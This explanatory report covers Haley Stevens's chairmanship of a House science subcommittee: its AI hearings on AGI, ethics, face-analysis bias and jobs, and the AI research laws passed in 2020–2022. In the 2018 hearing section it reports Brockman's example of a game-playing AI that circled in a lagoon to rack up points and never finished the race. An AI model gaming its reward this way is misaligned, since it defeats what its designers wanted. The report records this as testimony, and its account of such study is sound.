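# Haley Stevens as chair of the House Research and Technology Subcommittee: AI hearings and legislation, 2019–2022

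## The subcommittee Stevens took over in 2019

Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, entered the US House of Representatives in January 2019 and within weeks became chair of the Research and Technology Subcommittee of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. She held the post until the 117th Congress ended in January 2023. The subcommittee oversees the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research at universities, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements, guidance and technical standards. The United States had no general law on artificial intelligence in those years and no agency responsible for regulating it. Much of what Congress did about AI consisted of research programmes and requests to NIST for voluntary guidance, both of which fell within the subcommittee's jurisdiction.

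As of December 2026, Stevens is an "outgoing" representative (Vrabel, 2026, *I admire his strength*), having lost the Democratic primary for a Michigan Senate seat to Abdul El-Sayed earlier that year.

Stevens has linked two parts of her background to AI. Her master's degree covered philosophy and the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether a questioner can tell its answers from a person's. Before she ran for Congress, she worked at a digital manufacturing lab in Chicago, now called MxD, which catalogued future factory jobs with the staffing firm ManpowerGroup. The catalogue, published in 2017, listed 165 roles, according to Manufacturing USA's *Jobs Taxonomy*. Stevens has recalled that one of them was "digital ethicist". A ManpowerGroup executive told Congress that someone with a similar title helps a company make ethical decisions as it brings in new technology,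 according to Nextgov's *Experts Urge Congress to Consider Implications of AI Bias and Human-Robot Interactions* (2019).

### What the subcommittee can do

As chair, Stevens could choose hearing subjects, invite witnesses, and call in NSF and NIST officials to explain what they had done with the money and instructions Congress gave them. She and her colleagues could also write authorizing bills, which permit a programme and suggest its budget. These bills had to get through the full Science Committee, the House, the Senate and the president. The money came from separate appropriations bills, which start in a different committee. A bill from the Research and Technology Subcommittee could therefore become law and authorize a generous sum for AI research, but researchers could still receive much less.

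The subcommittee had no direct power over companies. It could not fine a developer, order a safety test or take a product off the market. Neither could NIST, a non-regulatory agency whose standards are binding only if a law or contract adopts them. Congress could instruct NIST to write guidance on AI risk, but firms would decide for themselves whether to follow it. Despite these limits, Stevens praised NIST as the "little agency that could" in *Ranking Member Stevens' Opening Statement at Hearing on AI Action Plan* (Stevens, 2026), when she was the subcommittee's ranking member, the senior member of the minority party.

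### How a hearing works

Before a hearing, the majority party's staff write a charter, a memo that sets out the purpose and the witness list. Witnesses also submit written testimony in advance. At the hearing, the chair and the ranking member make opening statements, and each witness gives a shorter version of their testimony in about five minutes. Members then take turns asking questions for five minutes each. The record usually stays open for two weeks so that members can send written questions, and the committee prints the answers in an appendix.

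The printed record often includes both the opening statement a member prepared and the one she delivered. Stevens's prepared text for September 2022 stated that ill-conceived or untested uses of AI had "caused great harm", but she said at the hearing that they had "on occasion caused damage". Both versions appear in the House Science Committee's *Trustworthy AI* (2023), which doesn't show whether she softened the line on purpose or just strayed from the text. Staff commonly draft these statements, so a prepared text is good evidence that a member was willing to endorse a position, but weaker evidence of how much she cared about it. A question she thought of during the hearing is probably better evidence of her interests, though members also ask questions to help a witness make a point or because a constituent asked them to. Inviting a witness also doesn't mean the chair shares his views.

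Stevens set the agenda only at her own subcommittee. The House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the record of a June 2019 hearing on AI ethics, lists her as an ordinary member of the full committee, chaired by Eddie Bernice Johnson of Texas.

### The June 2018 hearing on general AI

Seven months before Stevens arrived, the subcommittee, then under Republican control, held a hearing on artificial intelligence, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), a subject Congress rarely touched. Her predecessor, Barbara Comstock of Virginia, called it jointly with Randy Weber of Texas, who chaired the Energy Subcommittee. The full record is the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2018). In the charter, the majority staff wrote that the hearing was meant to examine the state of the technology, the difference between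 narrow and general intelligence, and what AGI research was under way and what it might lead to.

Three witnesses appeared. Tim Persons was chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress. Greg Brockman was co-founder and chief technology officer of OpenAI, then a nonprofit research company. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, represented AI4ALL, which introduces high school students from underrepresented groups to AI research. The fourth witness, Jaime Carbonell of Carnegie Mellon University, could not attend because of a medical emergency, but his written testimony went into the record.

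Persons drew the usual distinction between narrow AI, which handles a particular kind of task, such as preparing taxes or recognizing faces, and general AI, which would match or exceed human intelligence across the range of situations people deal with. Comstock illustrated the distinction with a machine that excels at poker but cannot parallel park a car. Brockman offered OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and counted starting companies and writing books as such work. He also thought that the difficulty of the tasks mattered as much as their number, since a system may do many things but only easy ones.

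Carbonell regarded AGI as a distant aim and used driving to illustrate how distant. A person who can drive a car can manage a small truck after a few awkward moments. A self-driving car's software, if moved to that truck, may miscalculate the distance to other vehicles because the camera sits higher, and may also brake and turn incorrectly. With the methods then in use, engineers had to retrain the system from scratch. Carbonell saw transfer learning, in which a system keeps what still applies from an earlier task and adjusts the rest, as a small step towards AGI.

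Li doubted that AGI was a useful category. In written answers after the hearing, she said that researchers had little consensus on whether the distinction between AI and AGI was necessary or even made sense. She cautioned against focusing on AGI when existing systems already affected finance, criminal justice and health care.

#### How soon

Comstock said AGI was decades away. Persons thought it unlikely for decades, if at all. Brockman disagreed, citing the growth in computing power. OpenAI had found that the computation used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012, a total increase of 300,000 times. Moore's law, under which chips double in power every 18 months, would have given a twelvefold increase over the same period. Brockman expected the growth to continue for at least five more years on proven hardware. He added that data was becoming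 less of a constraint because newer systems could learn from unlabelled text, as one of OpenAI's had done with 7,000 books.

This argument is about the inputs to AI systems and doesn't establish how capable those inputs will make them. Brockman claimed only that nobody could confidently rule out AGI.

Daniel Lipinski of Illinois, the subcommittee's ranking member, asked the two men why they differed, according to the House Science Committee's official transcript, *Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Persons replied that many in the field were "mildly skeptical" about the speed. He said that human intelligence is hard to imitate, especially when nobody has properly defined it, and that GAO's experts had talked more about helping people than replacing them. Lipinski then cut him off because his own five minutes were running out and he wanted to ask about jobs.

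The most interesting disagreement of the morning lasted only a few minutes and was not resolved. Neither side had much evidence. Persons was relying on a GAO forum of 21 experts held in July 2017, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, said such opinions were already a little dated. Foster leaned towards Brockman's view on computing power. He said the neural networks he had used in physics in the 1990s were not so different from the new ones, but the difference in computing power was "breathtaking".

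#### What could go wrong

Brockman told the members that the core danger of AGI was rapid change. He said this could come about if machines pursued goals that their operators had specified badly, if malicious people subverted systems already in use, or if the economy started to grow for its own sake without improving anyone's life. Nobody yet knew how hard it would be to make AGI act on its operators' values, he said, and a military arms race would push countries to deploy it before checking that it was safe. He said OpenAI's charter committed the company to leave time for safety work, and to assist a rival project that shared its values and came close to AGI first.

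Brockman gave his best illustration after the hearing, when Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked in writing whether an algorithm might one day override its data. OpenAI had trained a system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for a high score, assuming that it would score well by finishing the race quickly. The system found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same targets each time they reappeared, while its boat caught fire and crashed into others. The algorithm had done what the designers rewarded, which differed from what they wanted. As Brockman pointed out, it had not ignored its data.

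Carbonell was less worried about speed. In his answers, he argued that researchers were already on the best route to AGI, which was to solve the difficult components of intelligence first, spin off useful applications, and broaden gradually. This would leave "ample time to weigh the ethical implications" as systems appeared. That depends on progress staying gradual, which Brockman would not promise. Carbonell did point out that neural networks tend to forget what they learned earlier when new data overwhelms them, so a system that must always respect certain rules needs extra structure to retain them.

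Marc Veasey, a Texas Democrat, asked the panel about worst-case scenarios. Brockman compared imagining AGI to imagining the internet in the late 1950s, but with the next 60 years compressed into far fewer. Persons wanted members to be clear-eyed and not let science fiction guide them, and to consider risks in context, since those of automated vehicles differ from those of financial services. Li answered a later question with her own doomsday scenario, in which people wake up in 20 years to find that the technology's leaders and practitioners still lack diversity. Her immediate concern was bias. She cited a study that found widely used face recognition software was considerably more accurate for white men than for people with darker skin or for women.

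#### What the witnesses wanted from Congress

Brockman mainly asked governments to measure how fast AI was advancing and predict which abilities were likely to arrive when, so that they could plan on forecasts instead of intuition. He thought measurement was also the most practical place to begin international coordination, because the teams doing it in each country would have reason to talk to one another. When Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, raised the idea of a new agency, Brockman said existing ones would do and that he was encouraged to hear talk of giving NIST the task.

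Persons asked for more data sharing and for standards on safety and explainability, which is a system's ability to give reasons for its decisions. He also favoured regulatory sandboxes, in which regulators let firms test new products on a small scale under supervision. He thought AI's performance should be compared with current human practice, not with perfection. Li called for public funding for research and education, and for far more knowledge of AI in all three branches of government.

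Carbonell wanted a national AI centre and bigger budgets for the agencies that had long funded AI research, including NSF. To address the shortage of researchers, he also proposed charging companies about $30,000 for each skilled-worker visa they sponsored. At 100,000 visas a year, the fee would raise $3 billion, which he estimated would fund about 30,000 scholarships.

Very little of this was regulation of AI developers, and the subcommittee could act on much of it. NIST was already gaining prominence. Comstock announced at the hearing that she would introduce a bill that day to reauthorize the agency and direct it to support the development of AI. The Democrats who would soon take over emphasized other issues. Lipinski's opening statement focused on jobs and biased data, and Johnson, who would chair the full committee from 2019, wrote about preventing algorithmic bias. Of the twelve members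 who questioned the witnesses, only Lipinski pressed them on when AGI might arrive.

### The February 2019 executive order

Democrats won the House in November 2018, and on February 6, 2019, the Science Committee began work under their control for the first time in eight years. Thomas (2019) reported in *House Science Committee Debuts New Leadership* that all five subcommittee chairs were new to the committee. They included Stevens, who was a few weeks into her first term.

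On February 11, 2019, President Donald Trump set the federal agenda on AI by signing Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. He directed agencies that fund research to treat AI as a priority, to open more federal data and computing resources to AI researchers, and to favour AI skills in their fellowship and training programmes. He also directed the White House budget office to draft guidance for agencies on regulating uses of AI, with attention to civil liberties and to removing barriers to innovation, and gave NIST 180 days to produce a plan for federal work on technical standards. The order did not mention AGI, and it provided no new money, which only Congress could appropriate.

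## The 2019 hearings on AI ethics and on jobs

On June 26, 2019, Eddie Bernice Johnson opened the full Science Committee's hearing on the societal and ethical implications of AI. She objected that the Trump order treated ethics as an add-on to AI research. Stevens was the last of sixteen members to ask questions, according to the committee's transcript.

Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University, was mainly concerned about who controlled the technology. Only a handful of companies had the data and computing power to build large AI systems, and they used trade secrecy to keep outsiders from testing them. They also licensed the systems to other organizations under contracts the public never saw. She said a system that tracked vulnerable people perfectly could still harm them, so better accuracy would not be enough. She wanted Congress to require impact assessments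 before anyone bought or used an AI system, disclosure when AI was used in decisions about consumers, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. She also wanted companies to waive trade secrecy where it blocked oversight. Jerry McNerney doubted that companies could do this without losing ground to China. Whittaker replied that she meant access only for independent auditors and researchers.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, said companies were deploying AI that was "good enough", and that members should ask whom it was good enough for and at what. He described a study in which an image recognition system mislabelled objects in a picture of a room after researchers added an elephant. He expected technical faults like this to be easier to deal with than social ones. He said that people write their values into a system when they choose its data and task, and that technologists are not good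 at understanding human values. OpenAI had recently hired its first social scientist. Clark proposed federally funded centres where social scientists would work with engineers, and joint projects between government and industry on robustness, a system's ability to keep working safely in conditions it was not built for. He also wanted an agency such as NIST to test AI systems regularly and tell the public whom they were failing.

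Georgia Tourassi, who ran the Health Data Sciences Institute at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, was the most optimistic witness. Her team had built software that pulls information out of pathology reports for cancer registries, which left the staff more time for harder work. But she warned that many promising medical AI studies covered only one hospital and a small population. She offered the national laboratories as neutral places to test algorithms for as long as they were in use, and recommended funding research on ethics and law alongside the science, as the Human Genome Project had done.

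Two members asked about far more powerful AI. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, asked whether consciousness might emerge in AI systems as engineers increased their capacity. Joy Buolamwini, an MIT graduate researcher and founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, answered that this worry sometimes misses the problems of "dumb AI". She cited a study in which pedestrian-detection software missed children more often than adults. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat who also sat on Stevens's subcommittee, didn't accept that as a reason to dismiss the question. He compared humanity to the Neanderthals and asked what share of AI research went into preventing "self-awareness and ambition". Nobody gave him a percentage, but Clark said OpenAI had a safety team working on systems that reach their objectives in harmful ways, and that one approach was to have them learn values from people. Sherman said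 he did not want to be replaced by "a really nice new form of intelligence".

### How Buolamwini audited face analysis software

Buolamwini presented the hearing's most concrete evidence. Her research began when face-tracking software that worked for lighter-skinned colleagues failed to detect her face consistently until she put on a white mask. For *Gender Shades* (2018), she and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii on photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries. They labelled each person as male or female and rated their skin on dermatologists' Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). Each product then classified each face as male or female.

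For darker-skinned women, those rated IV to VI, the three products were wrong in 20.8%, 34.5% and 34.7% of cases, MIT News reported. For women rated VI, two of the products had error rates of about 47%, hardly better than the 50% expected from random guessing. *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019) gives an error rate of no more than 1% for lighter-skinned men.

Earlier tests had missed this partly because of the photographs they used. Facebook researchers reported 97.35% accuracy in 2014 on a standard set of faces that was 77.5% male and 83.5% white. A product can do well on such a set and still fail often on dark-skinned women, because the set contains so few of them.

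Another reason was that researchers usually compared men with women, or darker skin with lighter skin, but not both at once. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini showed the problem with this in *Actionable Auditing*, their 2019 test of Amazon's Rekognition. Rekognition mistook women for men 19% of the time, according to the Eticas Foundation's *Gender and racial bias across facial recognition systems*, but the error rate for darker-skinned women was 31%. If the test had equal numbers of darker- and lighter-skinned women, the rate for lighter-skinned women would be about 7%. For lighter-skinned men it was 0%. Buolamwini took the idea of looking at gender and race together from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who showed in 1989 that courts rejected Black women's discrimination claims unless they could prove bias against all women or all Black people.

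Two Amazon executives attacked the study. Buolamwini told the committee that their claims were false, including one that she had not made her method available, and more than 70 researchers signed a letter defending the work. However, the audit measured only how well software guesses a person's sex, so it does not establish the products' error rates at matching a face to a police photograph.

*Actionable Auditing*, by Raji and Buolamwini, found that IBM, Microsoft and Megvii had all released new versions of their products within seven months of the first audit, and that their error rates for darker-skinned women had dropped by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The accuracy gap between men and women has lasted longer. A later audit, *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024), tested several face analysis systems, including Amazon's, and found them less accurate for women than for men from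 the same region in every case.

Buolamwini asked Congress to fund this kind of research without leaving it dependent on the companies it examines. Amazon was then co-sponsoring NSF's grants on fairness in AI, and she said this made her less inclined to apply for them. She proposed a 0.5% tax on the revenue of six technology companies, which she estimated would raise more than $4 billion.

### Stevens's question and House Resolution 153

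Stevens spoke after most of these arguments had been made. She said the hearing was probably the most important one in Congress that day and that the time allotted was not enough. She quoted Buolamwini's testimony that society had arrived in the age of automation "overconfident and underprepared" and asked each witness how it was underprepared. She thought legislators were more behind than overconfident.

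Whittaker blamed overconfidence on marketing and wanted truth-in-advertising law to cover claims about AI. Clark said that people overestimated how reliable the systems were and that government lacked its own data on where the technology was heading. Buolamwini credited the first half of the phrase to the writer Cathy O'Neil and warned against assuming that good intentions lead to good results. Tourassi expected engineers to keep writing code faster than governments could write regulations, so she considered continuous testing essential. The question was broad, and Stevens did not press anyone on the answers or say which of the proposed regulations she would support.

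She used her remaining time to put House Resolution 153 in the record. She called it "H.R. 153", the designation for a bill, but it was a simple resolution, which states one chamber's opinion and has no legal force. Stevens was one of eight original cosponsors. Brenda Lawrence, another Michigan Democrat, had introduced it on February 27, 2019, and Ro Khanna, whose California district includes part of Silicon Valley, promoted it with her. Lawrence told the privacy association IAPP, in *Lawmakers introduce House resolution on ethical AI*, that she was thinking of Detroit, where only 53.4% of people were in the workforce and technology was "helping the few and not the many".

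The U.S. House of Representatives resolution *Supporting the development of guidelines for ethical development of artificial intelligence* (2019) listed ten aims, including explainable systems, privacy, accountability for all automated decisions, the chance to find meaningful work, and "safety, security, and control of AI systems now and in the future". It set no deadline for the guidelines and did not name anyone to write them.

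Facebook, IBM and software industry groups endorsed the resolution, according to AIwire's *House Resolves to Guide AI Ethics* (2019). The Intercept (2019) found this suspicious and compared it to ExxonMobil and the coal industry endorsing a resolution in favour of the environment. The comparison is a bit unfair to the text, since real oversight of all automated decisions would have cost these companies a lot. But nobody could enforce the resolution's aims, so the companies risked very little by endorsing them.

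The resolution gained two more cosponsors, for a total of ten, all Democrats, according to ProPublica's *H.RES.153*. The House referred it to the Science Committee the day Lawrence introduced it, but it never came to a vote. Democrats controlled that committee and Stevens chaired one of its subcommittees, so Republican opposition alone doesn't explain why the resolution didn't advance. At the June hearing, Jim Baird of Indiana, the ranking member of Stevens's subcommittee, announced that the committee was preparing a bipartisan bill on national AI strategy.

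### The September hearing on work

At the June hearing, Mikie Sherrill, a New Jersey Democrat, asked what AI would do to jobs, and Clark told her that nobody had the data to say. Stevens took up the subject at her own subcommittee on September 24, 2019. The hearing lasted 80 minutes, and only Stevens, Baird and Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, asked questions. The transcript is in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2019).

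Stevens argued in her opening statement that jobs would "transform, rather than disappear" as AI took over particular tasks and workers moved to others. She acknowledged that some people would lose their jobs, but said companies in her district were telling her they could not fill the ones they had. She cited a McKinsey Global Institute finding that existing technology could automate about half of all work activities. She also said that 65% of children then entering elementary school would end up in types of job that did not yet exist. She concluded that the country needed to train workers at every level, "from the factory floor worker to the radiologist", and ensure that all Americans shared the gains.

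She also asked whether employers would routinely use AI to monitor workers, how to weigh privacy against productivity, and how to keep people safe around robots. When she questioned the witnesses, she returned to robots and asked about ethics, but not about monitoring. Whittaker had already testified about monitoring in June, describing software that tracks call-centre workers' tone of voice and an Amazon system that could automatically dismiss warehouse workers who missed their targets. She said that Amazon workers in Michigan, Stevens's state, had walked out in protest at management by algorithm.

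#### Brynjolfsson's 27 tasks

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist then at MIT, gave Stevens's thesis its strongest support. He and his colleagues break each occupation into its tasks, usually 20 to 30, and judge which ones machine learning can do. He said a radiologist has 27 tasks, though his written testimony, Brynjolfsson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, gives 26. AI had become very good at one of them, reading medical images, he said, but was of little use for most of the others, such as counselling patients. He told the subcommittee that "massive unemployment is not the challenge of our era," because AI would fully automate few, if any, occupations, though it would affect all or nearly all of them.

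This method shows what a machine could do, but not how many people an employer will want afterwards. If software takes over a quarter of a radiologist's hours, a hospital might read more scans with the same staff or the same number with fewer radiologists. Brynjolfsson's forecast also relied on his view that AI was very far from general intelligence and that people would outperform machines at most tasks for decades. That view looks much less safe in 2026.

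He was more worried about slow growth and inequality. He said US productivity had grown by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 and by only 1.3% a year since 2005, though his written testimony put the earlier rate at just over 2.4%. He blamed the slowdown on firms that bought new technology without reorganizing their work or retraining their staff. When American factories first installed electric motors, productivity barely rose for 30 years, until a new generation of managers rearranged the machines.

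Brynjolfsson recommended that Congress:

- reinvent education around skills that machines lack, such as creativity and teamwork;
- tax capital and labour at comparable rates, and expand the tax credit for low-paid workers;
- spend more on federal research;
- admit more highly skilled immigrants;
- make it easier to start a business, partly by separating health insurance from employment.

Taxes, immigration and health insurance belonged to other committees.

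Stevens then asked Brynjolfsson which ethical problems were urgent. He said that systems trained on past human decisions about hiring, loans or parole repeat the biases in those decisions and may amplify them. He thought such bias might be easier to correct in software than in people, because researchers can feed a system many cases that differ in one characteristic and see how its output changes.

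#### Employers, researchers and a community college

Rebekah Kowalski of ManpowerGroup presented a survey of employers in which more than 90% expected digital technology to affect them within two years. Most (87%) planned to keep or increase their staff, while 9% expected cuts and 4% didn't know. Three-quarters thought they would need skills their workers lacked. The survey only partly supports Stevens's thesis, because it recorded two-year plans and grouped employers that expected to hire with those that expected no change.

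Kowalski also drew on the MxD catalogue of factory jobs. About 28% of its 165 roles were on the production floor, and she estimated that preparing workers for them would take one to two years. She warned that small and medium-sized manufacturers could least afford the training.

Asked by Stevens about robots, Arthur Lupia, who headed NSF's social science directorate, said a worker has to trust a machine but also needs an override button for when it is about to do the wrong thing. Pressing the button too early disrupts production, and pressing it too late can cause harm. NSF was funding research on when workers keep or lose that trust. It was also funding a Purdue University project to let 50 people at a time shadow a skilled tradesperson in virtual reality, because small firms find six-month apprenticeships expensive.

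Sue Ellspermann ran Ivy Tech, Indiana's community college system, which had 150,000 students. She said that 45% of Ivy Tech's graduates earned more than the median wage one year after finishing, up from 38% two years earlier but far below the college's goal of 80%. The college had cut courses from 16 weeks to eight because adults passed more of them that way. Ellspermann mainly asked for permission to spend part of the unemployment insurance fund, which had a $900 million surplus in Indiana, on retraining people before they lost their jobs.

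### What happened to the numbers and the forecast

No known study supports Stevens's 65% figure. Her sentence closely follows one in the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs* (2016), which attributed the number only to "one popular estimate". Cathy Davidson, an American scholar of education, had used it in her 2011 book *Now You See It*. The BBC radio programme *More or Less* looked into the claim in 2017 and found no research to support it. The general idea is reasonable. *New Frontiers* (Autor et al., 2024) estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that had appeared since 1940. But that change took nearly 80 years, and nobody can check a forecast about the whole careers of children who were five in 2019.

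The McKinsey figure is real, but it refers to working time, not jobs. *A Future That Works* (2017) divided about 800 occupations into some 2,000 activities and estimated that machines could technically perform activities that took up about half of working time. Machines could completely take over fewer than 5% of occupations. The estimate assumed that firms would adapt technology that had already been demonstrated, and it left out cost, regulation and public resistance. In McKinsey's middle scenario, employers would not automate half of the activities until about 2055. Stevens was right to use the figure as evidence of changing tasks, but "already available" made the change sound closer than McKinsey had estimated.

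Her forecast held up fairly well in its first six years. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel et al., 2025) tracked the mix of occupations in US survey data and found no clear disruption in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official pay records. Workers who used chatbots saw almost no change in earnings or hours, and the study ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

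In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied monthly records covering millions of people from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI can do and compared age groups within the same firms, so that a bad year at one company would not distort the result. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated where people use AI to replace work rather than assist with it.

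This doesn't prove that AI caused the decline, because technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and interest rates rose sharply in 2022. However, the pattern remained when the three economists left out technology firms. The finding also doesn't contradict the Danish study, which measured averages across all ages and mostly followed people who already had jobs.

The two sets of results are consistent if employers are keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners. Stevens would then be right that the occupations survive, but her statement didn't consider who gets into them. Training, the remedy she and most of her witnesses preferred, is also less help to a graduate who already has the skills but can't get a first job. All three studies use data from 2025 or earlier, before AI agents could do much of the longer work they handle in late 2026, so the studies can't rule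 out larger job losses since then.

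## AI research and standards laws, 2020 to August 2022

Eddie Bernice Johnson introduced the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act on March 12, 2020, nine months after Jim Baird told the Science Committee that a bipartisan bill on national AI strategy was coming. She was joined by Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, the committee's senior Republican, and four other members, according to House Science Committee Republicans' *Chairwoman Johnson and Ranking Member Lucas Introduce National Artificial* (2020). The bill eventually had 17 sponsors, including Baird but not Stevens, according to LegiScan's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020).

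The bill died in committee. Congress instead added AI provisions that built on it to the annual defense authorization act, which Trump vetoed in December. The House overrode the veto by 322 to 87 and the Senate by 81 to 13 (Inside Global Tech, *AI Update*, 2021), and the provisions became law on January 1, 2021.

In *Chairwoman Johnson Opening Statement for Hearing on Managing the Risks*, Johnson said that she led the legislation "alongside Ranking Member Lucas" (Johnson, 2022). At the same hearing, Stevens credited the Act to the committee as a whole. The most important AI law of Stevens's chairmanship was mainly Johnson and Lucas's. Her name is not on the bill, though she may have had some influence on the text, since a sponsor list doesn't show who negotiated it in private.

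### What the National AI Initiative Act set up

In the National AI Initiative Act, Congress defined AI broadly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. It assigned the work to federal agencies. AGORA, a database of AI laws, classifies the Act as applying primarily to government and not to the private sector (*National AI Initiative Act*, 2021). The Act gave companies no new legal duty to fix biased or unsafe systems they sold.

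The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020) contains most of the law's text. The law required the White House science office to open a National AI Initiative Office to serve as the government's point of contact on AI. It also gave a committee of agency officials two years to write a strategic plan, which they had to update at least every three years.

The Act also created a committee of outside experts, appointed by the commerce secretary, to advise the president on 13 subjects. These included jobs, legal accountability and "progress toward artificial general intelligence", a question Daniel Lipinski had raised in 2018. A subcommittee on law enforcement would advise on whether police use of face recognition needed more oversight and limits. Both groups could only make recommendations.

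NSF and other agencies could fund AI institutes for renewable five-year periods. Each institute would bring together universities, companies and other organizations to work on one sector, such as farming or health, or on a problem common to many sectors, such as trustworthiness. Institutes working on one sector also had to study the ethical and safety implications of using AI there.

The Act partly addressed Meredith Whittaker's complaint about who controlled data and computing power, through a task force on a National AI Research Resource. This shared system would give researchers and students computing time and data sets. Anna Eshoo, Anthony Gonzalez and Mikie Sherrill had proposed the task force in a separate bill, which Tiedrich and Yoon (2020) described in *Bipartisan Bill Seeks to Create National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force*. The task force would have 12 members,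 four each from government, universities and private organizations. Congress asked it for a plan but did not order anyone to build the resource.

#### The duties of NSF and NIST

NSF had to fund AI research and education, help universities recruit AI faculty, and pay for fellowships that let scholars of ethics, law and social science work on technology. It also had to run a five-year trial of faster grants, with shorter applications and AI as the first topic. Congress declared that the risks of AI might be apparent "as early as the basic research stage". It asked NSF to report on options for requiring an ethics or risk statement, but did not make applicants discuss those risks.

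NIST had two years to work with companies, universities and other agencies to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. The text, which AGORA reproduces, required common definitions of properties such as safety, fairness and explainability; methods for building and assessing trustworthy systems and reducing their risks; and case studies of organizations using the framework. NIST could not require anyone to use a particular product. It published the framework in January 2023.

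A less prominent clause directed NIST to develop best practices for documenting data sets used to train AI. The documentation would cover where the data came from, why it was collected, what uses the owner allows, and which populations it includes and leaves out. The information about populations would have been useful to buyers of the face analysis software that Joy Buolamwini tested.

The framework had more force only for the Energy Department, which had to review its policies for managing risk in AI projects and, where necessary, issue policies consistent with what NIST wrote.

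### The law on deepfake research

Stevens had a clearer role in a smaller law, the Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act, or IOGAN Act. Trump signed it on December 23, 2020, nine days before the AI Initiative Act took effect. It concerns research on deepfakes, which are realistic video, audio or images fabricated or altered with AI.

A generative adversarial network consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces fakes, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real examples. Each network learns from its errors, so the fakes become more convincing and the discriminator gets better at detecting them. Detection is hard to solve permanently because someone with a good detector can use it to train a better generator.

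Gonzalez, an Ohio Republican, sponsored the House bill, and LegiScan's *Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act* lists Stevens directly after him. The House passed the bill by voice vote on December 9, 2019, according to BillSponsor's *House Bill 4355* (2019). But Congress enacted the Senate companion bill, which LegiScan's *Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act* (2020) credits to Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, and Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican. The Senate passed that version on November 18, 2020, and the House passed it on December 8.

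The *Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act* (U.S. Congress, 2020) required NSF to support research on manipulated content, which could include detection tools, watermarks for AI-generated media, and how people respond to fakes. It required NIST to support research on measurements and standards for examining the technology behind such content. The Act gave the two agencies a year to report on whether they could work with private companies, including digital media firms, on detection.

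Although the law is named for generative adversarial networks, it also covers research on other technologies that "synthesize or manipulate content". Congress found that adversarial networks were unlikely to remain the only way to make credible deepfakes. The broader scope was sensible, because developers of image generators later turned to other methods, such as diffusion models.

In *Ranking Member Stevens Opening Statement for Hearing on AI Risk Management* (Stevens, 2023), Stevens said that she had "helped pass legislation targeting deepfakes". This describes her role fairly, though "targeting" might suggest a restriction. The law did not regulate who could make or share a deepfake, or require anyone to label one.

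### The privacy technology bill

Stevens introduced the Promoting Digital Privacy Technologies Act on February 4, 2021, with Gonzalez as her Republican partner. She worked on it with Senators Cortez Masto and Deb Fischer, a Nebraska Republican. The bill was meant to support research on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organizations use data about people with less risk of exposing any individual. Some of these tools compute on encrypted data, while others generate artificial records that resemble real ones.

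One well-known approach is differential privacy. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people in a group of 10,000 take antidepressants. Each person secretly flips a coin. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth. A "yes" reveals little about the person who gave it, because it may have been determined by the coin.

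The researcher can still estimate the total. If 2,000 people take antidepressants, about 75% of them and 25% of everyone else will say "yes", for a total of 1,500 + 2,000 = 3,500 "yes" answers. The researcher subtracts the 2,500 that the coins alone would produce and doubles the remaining 1,000 to get 2,000.

Differential privacy limits how much one person's true answer can alter the odds of any result. The limit is a factor of *e*<sup>ε</sup>, where ε (epsilon) is a number the researcher chooses. In the coin example the factor is 75/25 = 3, so ε is about 1.1. A smaller ε protects people better but adds more noise. Noise also makes results less accurate for small groups. In the coin example, the typical error is about 0.9 percentage points for 10,000 people and about 9 points for 100. Developers can use the same idea to train an AI system by limiting how much each person's record changes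 the model and adding noise to the changes.

Under the bill's text, printed in the Congressional Record's *Promoting Digital Privacy Technologies Act* (2022), NSF would fund research on protecting privacy while keeping data fair and accurate, on the limits of privacy tools, and on techniques that could defeat them. It would also fund free software and training for privacy specialists. NIST would consult companies and researchers on voluntary standards, and the White House science office would report to Congress within three years. Stevens told the House that the technology was "still immature" and that better tools would help the country carry out a privacy law if Congress passed one.

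In a press release headline, her office announced the vote as a victory for a bill "aimed at Strengthening Online Data Privacy Protections" (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, 2022). But the bill would not have given people a right to see, correct or delete their data, or stopped companies from collecting and selling it as before. Research was politically much easier to agree on than such rights and restrictions.

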